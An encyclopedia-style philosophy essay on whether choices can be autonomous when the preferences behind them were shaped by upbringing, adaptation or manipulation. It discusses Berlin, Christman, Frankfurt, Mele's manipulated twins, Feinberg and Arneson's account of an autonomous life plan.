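# Preference formation and autonomy: can a choice be autonomous when the preferences behind it were shaped?

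## Why would the shaping of preferences threaten autonomy?

Preference formation is how people come to want what they want. Parents, schools, friends, advertisers, religions, and the range of goods and careers within reach all shape a person's preferences, and sometimes she shapes them herself. Autonomy is self-government, which means living by choices and values that are one's own. Philosophers disagree about how preference formation bears on autonomy. If other people and the accidents of birth gave someone the preferences she chooses by, her choices may not be her own, and she may not benefit from getting what she has learned to want.

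A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another and to be more drawn to it. This section also calls preferences "desires", except where the difference matters. Some desires serve others. A woman may want money in order to buy a boat, and want the boat in order to sail. If she wants to sail for its own sake and not for its consequences, her desire to sail is basic. A desire for a means is easy to correct, since she will stop wanting the boat if she learns that it leaks. A basic desire can't be corrected by showing that its object fails to serve a further end, so the question of where the desire came from is harder to set aside.

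### The contented slave

Much of the modern debate goes back to the British political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 essay distinguished negative liberty, the absence of obstacles, from positive liberty, control over one's own life. Suppose a person is free, in the negative sense, when nothing stops her from doing what she wants. Then one can free her either by removing the obstacles or by removing the wants they block. Once a slave no longer wants to leave or to keep what she earns, nothing stops her from doing what she wants, so this definition counts her as free, even though slavery is about as clear a case of unfreedom as there is. Berlin made a similar point when he noted that one can end the pain of a wounded leg either by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg.

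According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), defenders of negative liberty usually revise the definition so that freedom depends less on actual wants. A person is free when nothing prevents her from doing whatever she *might* want to do. A locked door then limits the slave's freedom although she has no wish to go out. Republican theorists such as Philip Pettit instead locate her unfreedom in the owner's arbitrary power over her, which remains even if a kind owner never uses it. A few defenders of positive liberty accept the odd result that one can become freer by desiring less, as ascetics, Stoics and Buddhist sages tried to do. This is hard to accept because people whose options are severely restricted often only pretend to themselves that they have stopped wanting what others deny them, and because nobody would say that removing a desire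 by brainwashing liberates a person.

With the first two replies, we can reach the right verdict on the slave without knowing how she came to be content. This makes them attractive, but it also limits them, as a case with the same desires but no enslavement shows. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, the American philosopher John Christman (1991) imagined a woman whose culture fiercely taught her that women should never be anything but humble companions to their husbands, however unhappy or abused they are. She then moves to a society full of opportunities for women. Her husband abuses her but tells her that she can leave any time she wants. She stays, and ignores anyone who gives her reasons to reconsider.

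Nothing stands in this woman's way except her own desires. Christman holds that she is still unfree, because the process that gave her those desires never let her reflect on them in the light of reasonable alternatives. A strict defender of negative liberty could reply that she is free but badly off for other reasons. Even then, part of what has gone wrong lies in how she came to want this life, and counting the options open to her would not reveal it. Cases like hers moved attention from the obstacles a person faces to the origin of her desires. Richard Arneson wrote on the subject early, in "Freedom and Desire" (Canadian Journal of Philosophy, 1985), which Christman cites among the work on Berlin's questions.

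Berlin warned that dividing a person into two selves, though harmless at first, can lead to coercion in the name of freedom. A smoker who longs to be rid of her craving, for example, can be said to have a higher, rational self and a lower self of mere impulse. Someone can then argue that certain people are more rational than others and know better what the higher self wants. Eventually a ruler can coerce his subjects and tell them that he is setting them free. Christman responds by judging only how a desire formed, not what it is a desire for. A woman who adopts a strict religious life, even a subservient one, is free provided that she knew of other reasonable options, that these were really open to her, and that she weighed them. So, on this view, forcing her out of that life could not make her freer.

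This blocks the most dangerous step in Berlin's slippery slope, though perhaps not the earlier ones. A state that wants its citizens' desires to form well may still tax them to pay for public enlightenment, and some liberals object even to that. They think respecting a person means taking her choices at face value, so they decline on principle to examine the inner sources of her wants.

### Freedom and autonomy

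Freedom and autonomy are separate ideas that have been called by the same name. Freedom is the opportunity to act on one's desires. If the slave is to count as unfree, these must include desires one does not now have. Autonomy concerns whether one's desires and choices are one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), theorists generally distinguish the two this way, although some conceptions of positive freedom are much the same as autonomy.

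A person can be free to act as she wants without being autonomous. Suppose a driver turns left and then right through empty streets, with no roadblock or police officer to stop her. If she makes those turns because a craving for cigarettes is pulling her to the tobacconist, and she will miss a train she cares about as a result, she is not governing herself. She may still be autonomous in general, since a person can lack autonomy with respect to a single desire. Conversely, a political prisoner may be autonomous in her convictions, having thought hard about them and holding them firmly as her own, even though prison leaves her almost no opportunity to act on them.

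Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, distinguished freedom from autonomy to defend John Stuart Mill's absolute ban on paternalism (restricting a person's liberty against her will for her own good). Arneson defined freedom as the opportunity to act on desires, and autonomy as the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and bear responsibility for the results. A law that forbids someone to gamble away her savings may leave her with more options at sixty, and so with more freedom over her life as a whole, but it still prevents her from making that decision herself. Arneson also denied that a choice has to be calm or rational to be authentic, because an impulsive act can express a person's settled character.

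Autonomy as a right differs from autonomy as a way of living, and there are finer distinctions. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) separates four kinds of self-rule. A person has personal autonomy when she determines her conduct by her own most cherished values, moral autonomy when she chooses in line with her own moral convictions, and rational autonomy when she acts on what she believes to be the weightiest reasons. Agential autonomy requires only that her behaviour be a genuine action of hers, unlike a sneeze. The shaping of preferences bears most directly on personal autonomy. The wife in Christman's example may well determine her conduct by the values she cherishes most. If she lacks personal autonomy, it must be because those values are not her own in the relevant sense, which the definition leaves open.

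A preference's doubtful origin does not by itself give someone else the right to make the decision. Darwall compares parents who make a small child eat a healthful food with parents who press broccoli on a middle-aged daughter living at home again. The small child's protest may carry little weight, but the daughter's carries a great deal. Her parents would wrong her by overriding it, even if they were right about her health, because she has the authority to demand that they let her make her own choices. Darwall grounds that authority in her standing as a free and rational person, which does not seem to depend on where her dislike of broccoli came from. A doubtful origin instead threatens something closer to an achievement, which is actually living by one's own values. It would undermine the right to choose only if the shaping had gone so deep that it damaged the capacity to choose.

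### How preferences take shape

Upbringing is the earliest influence on preferences. A girl whose family sings in a choir every Sunday grows up preferring choral music to anything on the radio. She acquired the taste before she could judge it, and had no earlier preferences by which to accept or refuse it. This makes childhood awkward for any theory of autonomy. Christman concedes that his model assumes adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, an assumption he calls "highly artificial".

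Preferences also adjust to the options available. A man who cannot afford to live by the sea begins to find the coast damp and overrated. Nobody set out to change his mind, and he may never notice that it changed. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. A slave's contentment with slavery is an extreme case.

Deliberate influence by others can also threaten autonomy. A drinks company shows its lemonade among laughing friends on a beach every summer, until a viewer reaches for the brand without thinking. A friend who talks her out of lemonade by describing what sugar does to teeth is also trying to change what she wants, but gives her something to assess. The advertisement works largely by bypassing, which means changing what a person wants without engaging her capacities to reflect, assess and decide.

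Finally, people deliberately shape their own desires, which is called character planning. For example, a student who would like to enjoy studying leaves her phone with a neighbour and reads for an hour each evening, until she begins to look forward to it. She does this because she wants to want to study, which is a higher-order desire (a desire about one's own desires).

In practice these routes overlap. The wife in Christman's example owes her wishes to her upbringing, to the few options she grew up with, and to people who meant her to have exactly those wishes. For all the routes, Christman also distinguishes between changes of desire that come through a change of belief and changes that are plainly causal. In the first kind, the person can go back over the reasoning and look for a mistake. As an example of the second, he describes wanting to sleep while he was writing, because he had had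 a short night and his coffee had worn off. No amount of information about his body would have removed the desire. He would have preferred to go on working, so he counts the desire as not autonomous. On this view, a desire can fail to be one's own even when nobody has manipulated the person who has it.

Most people would say that these influences threaten autonomy to very different degrees, brainwashing the most and the student's evening hour the least. A sceptic about autonomy replies that the differences are superficial, because the student's wish to be studious was shaped too, perhaps by parents who praised her for reading.

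### The sceptical argument

Set out in steps, the sceptic's case is this:

1. A choice is autonomous only if the preferences behind it are the chooser's own.
2. Every preference has causes that the chooser did not choose.
3. The standards by which she reviews her preferences have such causes too.
4. A preference with unchosen causes can become her own only if she approves it by standards that are free of such causes.
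5. So no choice is autonomous.

The first premise nearly restates the definition of autonomy, and the second is hard to dispute when one considers childhood. The third addresses the objection that people can step back and judge their preferences. They can, but their past also shaped how they judge. If a woman's upbringing made her want to serve her husband, it probably also made her admire women who do, so her approval of her wish has the same source as the wish. She could examine that approval, but the examination would need checking too, and so on, with no natural end. This regress is a standard objection to theories that base autonomy on a person's endorsement of her own desires.

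The fourth premise often goes unstated, but the argument is not valid without it. Its appeal comes from extreme cases such as brainwashing. If captors implant in a prisoner both a new loyalty and the standards by which he approves of it, his approval does nothing to make the loyalty autonomous. The sceptic draws the same conclusion about approval based on any standard that came from outside the person, and so about approval based on any standard at all.

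Most replies attack the fourth premise. On structural accounts, whether a preference is a person's own depends only on her present state of mind, so the right kind of endorsement now makes it hers, whatever lies behind her standards. On historical accounts, it depends on how the preference came about, but only some causes disqualify it, such as those that kept her from reflecting on it, and she need not have chosen the others. Defenders of substantive accounts reject the premise because they think a person's preferences stop being her own when other people constrain her desires and plans, not merely because the preferences have causes. Those who equate autonomy with competence deny the first premise instead, since for them autonomy is the ability to deliberate and respond to reasons, whether or not the person's preferences pass a further test of being her own. Kantians deny the third, because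 they hold that the moral law by which a rational will governs itself takes no content from desire or circumstance. Their reply covers only moral choices, so it is of little help to someone wondering whether her taste in careers or husbands is her own.

One objection to the sceptic is that the conclusion is absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible notion of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, because responsibility and protection against paternalism, among other things, depend on that status. The sceptic can answer that a useful idea may still be false. A better objection concerns the support for the fourth premise. People recoil from brainwashing because they think it destroys something that an ordinary upbringing, or an argument with a friend, leaves intact. If every outside cause destroyed it equally, the brainwashed prisoner would have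 lost nothing that his neighbours still have, and his case could not serve as a warning about theirs. This does not refute the premise, since the sceptic may have other grounds for it. But it shows that a successful reply must explain what the captors took from the prisoner that the choir-singing parents left their daughter.

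## Is present endorsement enough, or does the history of a preference matter?

Around 1970, two American philosophers, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, proposed that a desire is a person's own when she endorses it at a higher level, roughly meaning that she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act. On this structural account, the sceptical argument fails. But present endorsement does not seem to distinguish the brainwashed prisoner from the choir-singers' daughter, because the prisoner also approves of his new loyalty.

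### Endorsing a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) defines a person's will as the desires that actually move her to act. If she wants a certain desire to be her will, she has what he calls a second-order volition. This is more than wanting to have the desire. A doctor who treats addicts may want to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

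Frankfurt then describes three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always loses to it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the wish to refrain, so he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moves him. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt also counts animals and very young children as wantons. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. His will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought about it. But Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely because he has made the craving his own.

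Dworkin applied the same idea explicitly to autonomy. In a 1981 essay, "The Concept of Autonomy", he held that a person is autonomous if he identifies with his desires, goals and values, provided that the identification has "procedural independence", which hypnosis and manipulation would remove. This condition concerns how the person came to identify with his desires, so Dworkin's account was already partly historical. In 1988 he dropped the identification requirement and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept or change them in the light of higher-order preferences. Someone can have this capacity even if she dislikes many of her preferences.

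Frankfurt's account has no such proviso. He saw no incoherence in supposing that forces beyond anyone's control determine who has a free will. In a footnote he went further and imagined that another person had deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He held that the addict and the other person would both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment, each of whom is fully responsible for its going on.

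Autonomy may not require endorsement at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "identifying" with a trait can mean admitting that one has it or approving of it. Someone can admit to an addiction that rules her, so admitting to a trait is not enough for autonomy. But requiring approval seems too strict, since people do not fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. A man may wish he were less stubborn without thinking of his stubbornness as alien to him. Much later, this objection led Christman to require something weaker than approval.

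### What makes the endorsement one's own?

If a desire is a person's own because she endorses it, what makes the endorsement her own? Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised this problem by asking whether someone could be what Frankfurt called a wanton about her second-order desires. Suppose a student wants to look at her phone, but wants to want to study. She also wants to be an easy-going person who doesn't fuss about such things. Her higher-order desires conflict, and she may not care which prevails. Watson argued that second-order volitions are desires like any others, so adding them only increases "the number of contenders". A third-order desire could settle the conflict only if something gave that desire authority in turn.

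Frankfurt anticipated this objection in 1971 and answered that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire. If she wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work, the question of whether she wants to want this does not arise, and her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson found this reply unconvincing. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider any higher-order desires, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, that additional element explains why the desire is hers, and the hierarchy of desires does not.

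In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt tried to show that a person can stop deliberating for a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, he now required that no other desire oppose the higher-order volition, and that the person judge that further deliberation would not change her mind. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain this with Frankfurt's example of someone checking a sum, who could go on checking forever. Stopping out of boredom would be arbitrary, but he has a good reason to stop if he is confident that every further check would give the same answer.

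The comparison is only partly successful. A sum has a right answer, and the man's repeated checks give him good reason to be confident that he has found it. It is less clear what a woman could be right about when she stops reviewing her wish to serve her husband. One possibility is that there are objectively good reasons for the wish. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, rejects this reading of "decisive" because her autonomy would then depend on reasons she may neither know nor care about, rather than on her own judgments. The other possibility is that she is right about being settled, which does stop the regress. But being settled is a psychological condition that a sufficiently skilled brainwasher could produce.

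Frankfurt kept revising his account. An addict who has wearily given up fighting his craving may have no opposing desire left, and may be right to expect that further thought would change nothing, but nobody would say that he identifies with the craving. In 1994 Frankfurt therefore added that a person must be active in identifying with her desire, so that her will determines itself. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters grants that Frankfurt's later notions end the regress, but argues that they still fail because identification requires too much of a person and mere satisfaction with one's desires requires too little.

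Watson himself distinguished what a person wants from what she values, meaning the principles and ends she would describe in a cool moment as making up a good and defensible life. A woman raised to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it even though she no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson classes her aversion with hunger and anger, because it persists whatever she judges to be good. He adds that nobody can step back from all her values at once, since she needs some of them to criticise the others. This explains why reflection has to stop somewhere, but not why the values where it stops should count as *hers*. The philosopher J. David Velleman raised this question about Watson's values, as Watson had about Frankfurt's volitions.

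### The psychological twins

All these proposals describe a mind without inner conflict. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the American philosopher Alfred Mele asked what we should think if someone manufactured such a mind. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, and has thought carefully about this for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth those values and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth wakes up devoted to her work, reflects on her devotion, and endorses it without reservation.

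Ann and Beth are now psychological twins, since their minds match in every respect that a structural account can consider. If autonomy depended only on a person's present state of mind, they would be equally autonomous in their devotion to philosophy. Most people think that Ann is autonomous in this and Beth is not. If that is right, autonomy must depend on something else as well, and the obvious candidate is how each woman came to have her values. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, thinks that twin cases are perhaps the most compelling motivation for historical accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares autonomy on such accounts to a sunburn, because a burn that looks exactly like a sunburn isn't one unless the sun caused it.

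A structuralist could still look for a present difference between Ann and Beth. David Shoemaker suggested that someone under mind control cannot critically examine and alter her implanted values. That may be true of crude brainwashing, but Weimer replies that the brainwashers can leave Beth's powers of reflection alone and make the new values central to her. She will then use those values to judge the rest of her life and seldom think of judging them, just as Ann does with hers.

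Frankfurt instead thought it irrelevant to moral responsibility whether natural forces or other people's designs shaped a person's character. Even if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, he wrote in 2002, that person is morally responsible for the choices it leads to. People are "fashioned and sustained, after all, by circumstances over which we have no control". *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes an earlier passage in which he also held that how autonomous a choice is does not depend on where the conditions that led to it came from.

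Talbert has a good case about blame. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, discusses another of Mele's examples, in which manipulators turn a gentle woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then injures somebody out of malice, the malice is real and guides what she does, and her victim can reasonably resent it without first asking how she became malicious. But one can accept this and still think that she is not autonomous. John Martin Fischer has suggested that people who hesitate to hold victims of manipulation responsible are really noticing that the victims have lost their autonomy, which on his view is not required for responsibility. Blame concerns the attitude that an action expresses towards other people, while self-government concerns who or what settles how a person lives. Beth had years of considered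 judgments about how to live, and the dean overruled them.

Frankfurt could reply that the dean wronged Beth as she used to be, but that Beth as she is now governs herself. This is probably the best reply a structuralist can give, but it has an awkward consequence. If the dean had left some of her old values in place, they would conflict with her new ambitions, and she would be less autonomous on Frankfurt's account than if he had erased them all.

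The case also does not depend on there being a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a kind woman whose values change overnight because of a freak electromagnetic storm above her house. If a storm had made Beth a workaholic, nobody else would be governing her, yet many people would still hesitate to call the new devotion hers. Xiaofei Liu thinks that cases of this kind favour explaining what goes wrong by the manipulator's role. De Marco replies that the bypassing of the victim's own capacities can still explain it. This matters a good deal for preference formation in general, since circumstances shape most people's preferences more than manipulators do.

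### Christman's conditions

John Christman's account of 1991 is the best-known attempt to state which histories disqualify a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, reproduces its three conditions. In slightly plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
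2. her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the reflection in question is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman's minimal rationality requires little more than the absence of obvious inconsistency. A person's beliefs must not plainly contradict one another, and if she prefers sailing to hiking and hiking to chess, she must prefer sailing to chess. He deliberately does not require her to have had good reasons for the desire, to have chosen it, or even to approve of it. He also does not exclude any process as such. Someone who knowingly asks a hypnotist to make her enjoy exercise may end up with a fully autonomous liking for it, because she wanted her tastes formed that way. Since Christman asks only whether she resisted and whether anything stopped her from reflecting, he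 does not need a higher-order desire to make the lower-order one autonomous.

Beth fails the test because she did not attend to the process, which she knew nothing about, and would certainly have resisted it if she had known. This verdict depends on what Beth would have thought before the brainwashers finished, since afterwards she might be delighted with what they did.

A child raised in a faith is a harder case. Suppose a girl's parents take her to church from infancy, and at thirty she is devout. She did not resist at three, but a three-year-old can't attend to the formation of her own values. Whether she would have resisted if she had been able to depends on the standards we imagine her using. She had none of her own at three, and the ones she has at thirty come largely from the church. Christman's conditions give clearer answers about her later childhood. If her parents answered her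 questions at ten and let her read what she liked at fifteen, she had chances to resist and did not take them. If they taught her that doubts come from the devil, and she didn't resist because fear inhibited her self-reflection, her faith fails the test. Two women with the same creed can therefore get different verdicts, which seems right.

Christman later replaced the question about resistance. According to Weimer, his 2007 account requires that the person would not feel alienated from the preference if she engaged in sustained critical reflection on it, given an adequate description of how it formed. Feeling alienated means experiencing the preference as a constraint and wanting to be rid of it, which is more than failing to approve of it. The stubborn man can pass this test, and we no longer have to guess what a toddler would have resisted. The devout woman of thirty might learn how she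 came to believe, perhaps by talking to her mother or reading about the history of her church. She may be at peace with what she learns, or she may discover that the elders hid things from her and feel sick whenever she prays.

The change that improves the test for children gives a worse answer about Beth. Weimer objects that a person's reaction in the imagined situation depends on her present state of mind, so the test will have trouble with exactly the cases that made people want a historical account. The twins could react differently, since they would be reacting to different histories. If both women hate manipulation, Ann will read her own history calmly and Beth will be horrified by hers. But suppose Ann doesn't care where values come from, as long as the work gets done. The brainwashers will have copied this attitude too, so Beth reads the dean's file, shrugs and returns to her desk,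 and she passes the test. Christman also requires that nothing distort the imagined reflection, and one could say that Beth's implanted indifference distorts it. But saying so requires having already decided that the indifference is not really hers because of where it came from, and then her reaction plays no part in the verdict.

### Mele's condition

Mele's test applies directly to a value's history. In *Autonomous Agents* he calls a person "compelled" to have a value, and so not autonomous in having it, when she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, because of this, is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include rationally assessing and revising her values, and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value when her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions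 in which she could give it up, and those conditions will not arise without her.

Shaping a preference undermines autonomy only if it bypasses the person's judgment and leaves her unable to give the preference up. A devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, but if he became devoted through years of looking after them, the devotion is no less his. A jingle that gave a shopper a liking for a brand of lemonade bypassed her judgment, but if she can drop the liking as soon as she notices it, it has little influence over her.

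Mele adds two exceptions. A person is not compelled to have a value if she arranged the bypassing herself. She is also not compelled if she has, or once had, other values that would support her identifying with the new one, unless those values are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she never asked for. So if Beth had often wished she were more dedicated, the dean's intervention would still have been outrageous, but the resulting devotion might count as hers. In Mele's story, though, Beth had firmly rejected Ann's way of life. The brainwashers bypassed her judgment and left her with no standpoint from which to reject her new values, so she is compelled to have them.

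For the child raised in a faith, the result depends first on her age. A three-year-old has hardly any capacities for control over her mental life, so there is little for her parents to bypass. By ten she can ask why God allows earthquakes. Parents who try to answer engage her capacities, while parents who punish her for asking bypass them. Whether she is compelled also depends on what she can do as an adult. Many people leave the religion of their childhood, though it is often very hard. If she could do the same, her faith is not compelled, even if the teaching was fairly heavy-handed. If the punishments left her so terrified of hell that she cannot even consider leaving, her faith probably is compelled.

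This seems a sensible way to sort religious upbringings, but it has an unwelcome consequence. If parents can bypass only capacities that already exist, then the earlier someone implants a value, the less likely it is to fail Mele's test. De Marco and Cyr discuss the limiting case, also devised by Mele. A goddess, Diana, knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, and creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do just what she wants thirty years later. She does all her work before he is born, and nobody bypasses his capacities once he has them, so in this respect he is no different from anyone else whose behaviour has earlier causes.

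### Can one demand a good history without condemning every upbringing?

A historical account that required a person to have helped form each of her values would rule out every upbringing, since no small child meets that condition. Talbert mentions David Zimmerman's distinction between positive historical conditions, which require that a person contributed to her own development, and negative ones, which require only that certain damaging influences were absent. Christman and Mele propose negative conditions, so an ordinary childhood can satisfy them.

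It is unclear whether there is a principled line between damaging and ordinary influences. Derk Pereboom raises this problem in his four-case argument about moral responsibility, in which a man called Professor Plum commits murder. In the first case, neuroscientists cause Plum to decide on the murder by stimulating his brain from a distance. In the second, they programme him at the start of his life and then leave him alone. In the third, his community strongly indoctrinates him as he grows up. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them. A sceptic can make the same argument about autonomy. Michael McKenna starts from the fourth case instead. He argues that an open-minded person should reserve judgment about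 Plum there, and so should also reserve judgment about him in the first.

For autonomy, the most promising place to draw a line in the series is between the first two cases, remote control and programming from birth. The scientists with the button interfere with a man who already has values and his own way of weighing them, whereas the programmers act before he has any values to override. The dean and the captors also interfered with people who could already judge for themselves, bypassing Beth's and the prisoner's judgment when they ought to have consulted it. Parents who take a small child to choir practice don't bypass her judgment, because they are among the people helping her acquire it.

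Parents can still do harm if they leave a child unable to question what they taught her, or too frightened to try. This stunts a capacity the child would otherwise have developed, whereas the dean disregarded a capacity that Beth already had in working order. A historical account needs to rule out both kinds of harm. If it does, the description of Plum's indoctrination by his community covers more than one case, and we have to ask whether the indoctrination left him able to reconsider his selfishness.

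This view implies that Ernie, or a Plum programmed at birth whose capacities developed normally, can be as autonomous as the rest of us. Many people will reject that implication, but it is hard to say what Diana took from Ernie. Without her, he would have had other unchosen beginnings or, more likely, would never have existed. De Marco and Cyr observe that philosophers who find a relevant difference between some manipulated people and ordinary people often accept that other manipulated people are responsible. It seems reasonable to accept that in these cases.

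### Feinberg on gradual self-creation

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg answered the sceptic by describing how character develops. He conceded that nobody can make herself from nothing, because a self must already exist to do the making. Heredity and early surroundings give a child a rudimentary character that she did not choose. She makes her first small choices from that character, and these choices, along with further outside influences, help to form a slightly more definite character, from which she makes her next choices. Her own share in the process grows at every stage, until at some more or less arbitrary point we call her an adult and treat her as in charge of herself.

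At eight, the choir singers' daughter might ask to sing the low part because she likes the older girls who sing it. At twelve, she gets tired of hymns and persuades her parents to pay for drum lessons. Through drumming she makes new friends, who introduce her to opinions that nobody at home holds. At twenty, she returns to choral music and can now say what she hears in it. Her parents gave her the initial taste for it, but much of what now sustains that taste is her own doing.

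The sceptic can reply that the three-year-old's first choice came entirely from a character she did not choose. That choice and outside influences then shaped her next character, so it too came entirely from things she did not choose, and the same holds for every later stage. At twenty she is therefore no closer than she was at three to having standards free of unchosen causes, which is what the sceptic demands.

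This reply is correct, and it shows that Feinberg does not meet the sceptic's standard. He offers a different one, on which a preference is a person's own to the extent that her judging and choosing helped to form or keep it, wherever the judging self came from. This standard is easier to meet, but whether it is a lower standard for the same thing depends on what people wanted from self-government. Roderick Chisholm had argued that every free agent is a "prime mover unmoved". In his 1971 essay, Frankfurt asked why anyone should care about being one, since it would make no discernible difference to a person's life. The same can be said of having standards of judgment free of unchosen causes. Nobody has ever had them, and a person who did would have no basis for preferring one way of life to another. The capacities that Feinberg describes make a difference that anyone can see, since the daughter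 uses hers and the prisoner's captors bypassed his.

However, gradual self-creation does not make people ultimately responsible for what they are, or fully deserving of praise or blame for it, as some may have hoped autonomy would. It supports the more modest claim that a life can be more or less a person's own work, and that most adults have done enough of that work for others to treat them as in charge of their lives.

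Feinberg's answer also implies that Beth could gradually make her implanted values her own, which a strict historical account does not allow. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends Frankfurt's view by pointing out that nobody had control over the character with which she began life as an agent. If people can nevertheless become free, Cyr argues, it must be possible to act freely from such a character, even for someone who acquired hers from manipulators last night. This overlooks a difference between the two cases, because brainwashing destroyed values that Beth already had, while a child's first character destroys nothing. But if a child can gradually make an unchosen character her own, it is hard to see why Beth could never do so. Ten years on, her devotion to philosophy might have ended her marriage, and she might have thought hard about whether it was worth it, given up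 some of the values that the dean put into her, and kept others that she could now drop. The values she kept would then seem about as much hers as most people's are, although the dean still had no right to do what he did. The reverse can also happen. Mele's addict deliberately acquires a craving and then cannot get rid of it, so a preference with a blameless origin stops being under the addict's control.

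## What does Arneson say an autonomous life requires?

In "Autonomy and Preference Formation", a 1994 essay for a volume in honour of Joel Feinberg, Arneson says that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she decided to live as she does, and partly on whether she would still reconsider if she had reason to. His account allows that she can choose a way of life carefully and later lose control of it, as Mele's addict does, or inherit one and gradually make it her own.

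### A plan of life and a review trigger

In the essay's central passage, which Weimer quotes, Arneson writes that to live an autonomous life, a person must decide on a plan of life through critical reflection. While she carries out the plan, she must remain disposed to review it if "disturbing or unanticipated evidence" indicates that she should. She decides how much contrary evidence would start a review, and we can call this amount her review trigger. She must also remain disposed to review her choice of trigger if surprising evidence calls it into question.

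Because Arneson asks only for a disposition, a person can meet the last two requirements without ever reviewing anything. He thinks it would be a mistake to demand that she exercise critical reason continuously, or even frequently. If all goes well, he says, she "might sail through life" without meeting any evidence that calls for it. She also does not have to know everything that bears on her plan. In this respect autonomy demands less than welfare did in his early essays. Arneson recalls in *Description of Research* that he then took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences that would withstand full information and critical scrutiny.

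Weimer sides with Arneson in thinking that an autonomous person is ready to respond to important changes, whether or not any have occurred. Two women might belong to the same political party for forty years without it ever giving either of them a good reason to leave. The first would think about leaving if she had such a reason, while the second would stay whatever she learned. Their political lives look the same from the outside, but only the first woman's loyalty depends on how the party behaves. Weimer rejects a weaker requirement, on which it is enough that a person has never neglected evidence that called for review. The second woman would meet that requirement because she has never come across such evidence.

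To see how the three requirements work together, suppose Agnes, a 26-year-old nurse, is thinking of joining a contemplative order. Before deciding to enter, she stays at the convent for three months, compares the life there with the career and family she might otherwise have, and talks to a sister who has been there for forty years and to a woman who left. She has met the first requirement, even if her decision turns out to be a mistake.

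Before taking her vows, Agnes also decides what would make her reconsider them. The older sisters have warned her that the first winter is lonely and that prayer can feel empty for months. She decides that neither will count as a reason, since otherwise she would reopen the question every winter. But she will reconsider if prayer has meant nothing to her for three years, or if she finds that the order mistreats its members. When she cries through her first winter and carries on, she is not being closed-minded, because she expected to be lonely and took it into account. If she discovers in her eighth year that the prioress beats the novices, this meets one of her conditions. If she is autonomous, she will then ask herself whether to stay, though she may well decide to stay to protect the novices.

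The last requirement concerns Agnes's decision to wait through three years of emptiness before reconsidering her vocation. She chose that period because the novice mistress told her that dry spells nearly always end within it. When she is halfway through that period, a visiting doctor tells her that several sisters with the same complaint turned out to be depressed, and that the ones who waited longest were the hardest to treat. This casts doubt on her reason for waiting three years, though it does not show that she has no vocation. She ought to reconsider the period, and if she shortens it, she may have to reconsider her vocation immediately.

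Weimer reads Arneson as letting the person set only the first trigger, so Agnes doesn't need a second trigger to tell her when to review the first, and a third to tell her when to review the second. On this reading, whether the doctor's news calls her choice of trigger into question is a matter of fact, and she can get it wrong. Arneson can then avoid the kind of regress that troubled Frankfurt's account of higher-order desires without appealing to a further attitude of hers.

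### Measuring autonomy over time

Arneson also distinguishes two ways of measuring autonomy. As Weimer explains them, the global method counts a preference as autonomous for as long as the person has it, provided it developed autonomously. The aggregative method also requires her to maintain it autonomously, which means keeping it in a way that leaves her able to review it and give it up when there is reason to. Philosophers also call a theory of autonomy "global" if it assesses whole lives and "local" if it assesses single desires. Arneson's account is global in this second sense, but he rejects the global method of measuring.

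Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist, shows why the choice of method matters. After careful reflection, Alice decides to make herself a heroin addict so she can study certain experiences first-hand. Later she becomes convinced that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and judges that she ought to get rid of the craving immediately, but she can't. Suppose she decided in January, could still have stopped in March, and could not by June. On the global method, her desire for heroin is autonomous throughout, because there was nothing wrong with her reflection in January. On the aggregative method, the desire was autonomous in March but is not in June.

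The aggregative verdict seems right. By June, Alice is stuck with a desire that she rationally wants to lose, and it is hard to see how she is governing herself by having it. The global method does capture the fact that the addiction is her own doing. But one can hold her responsible for it, and agree that nobody should have overruled her in January, without saying that her craving is still autonomous.

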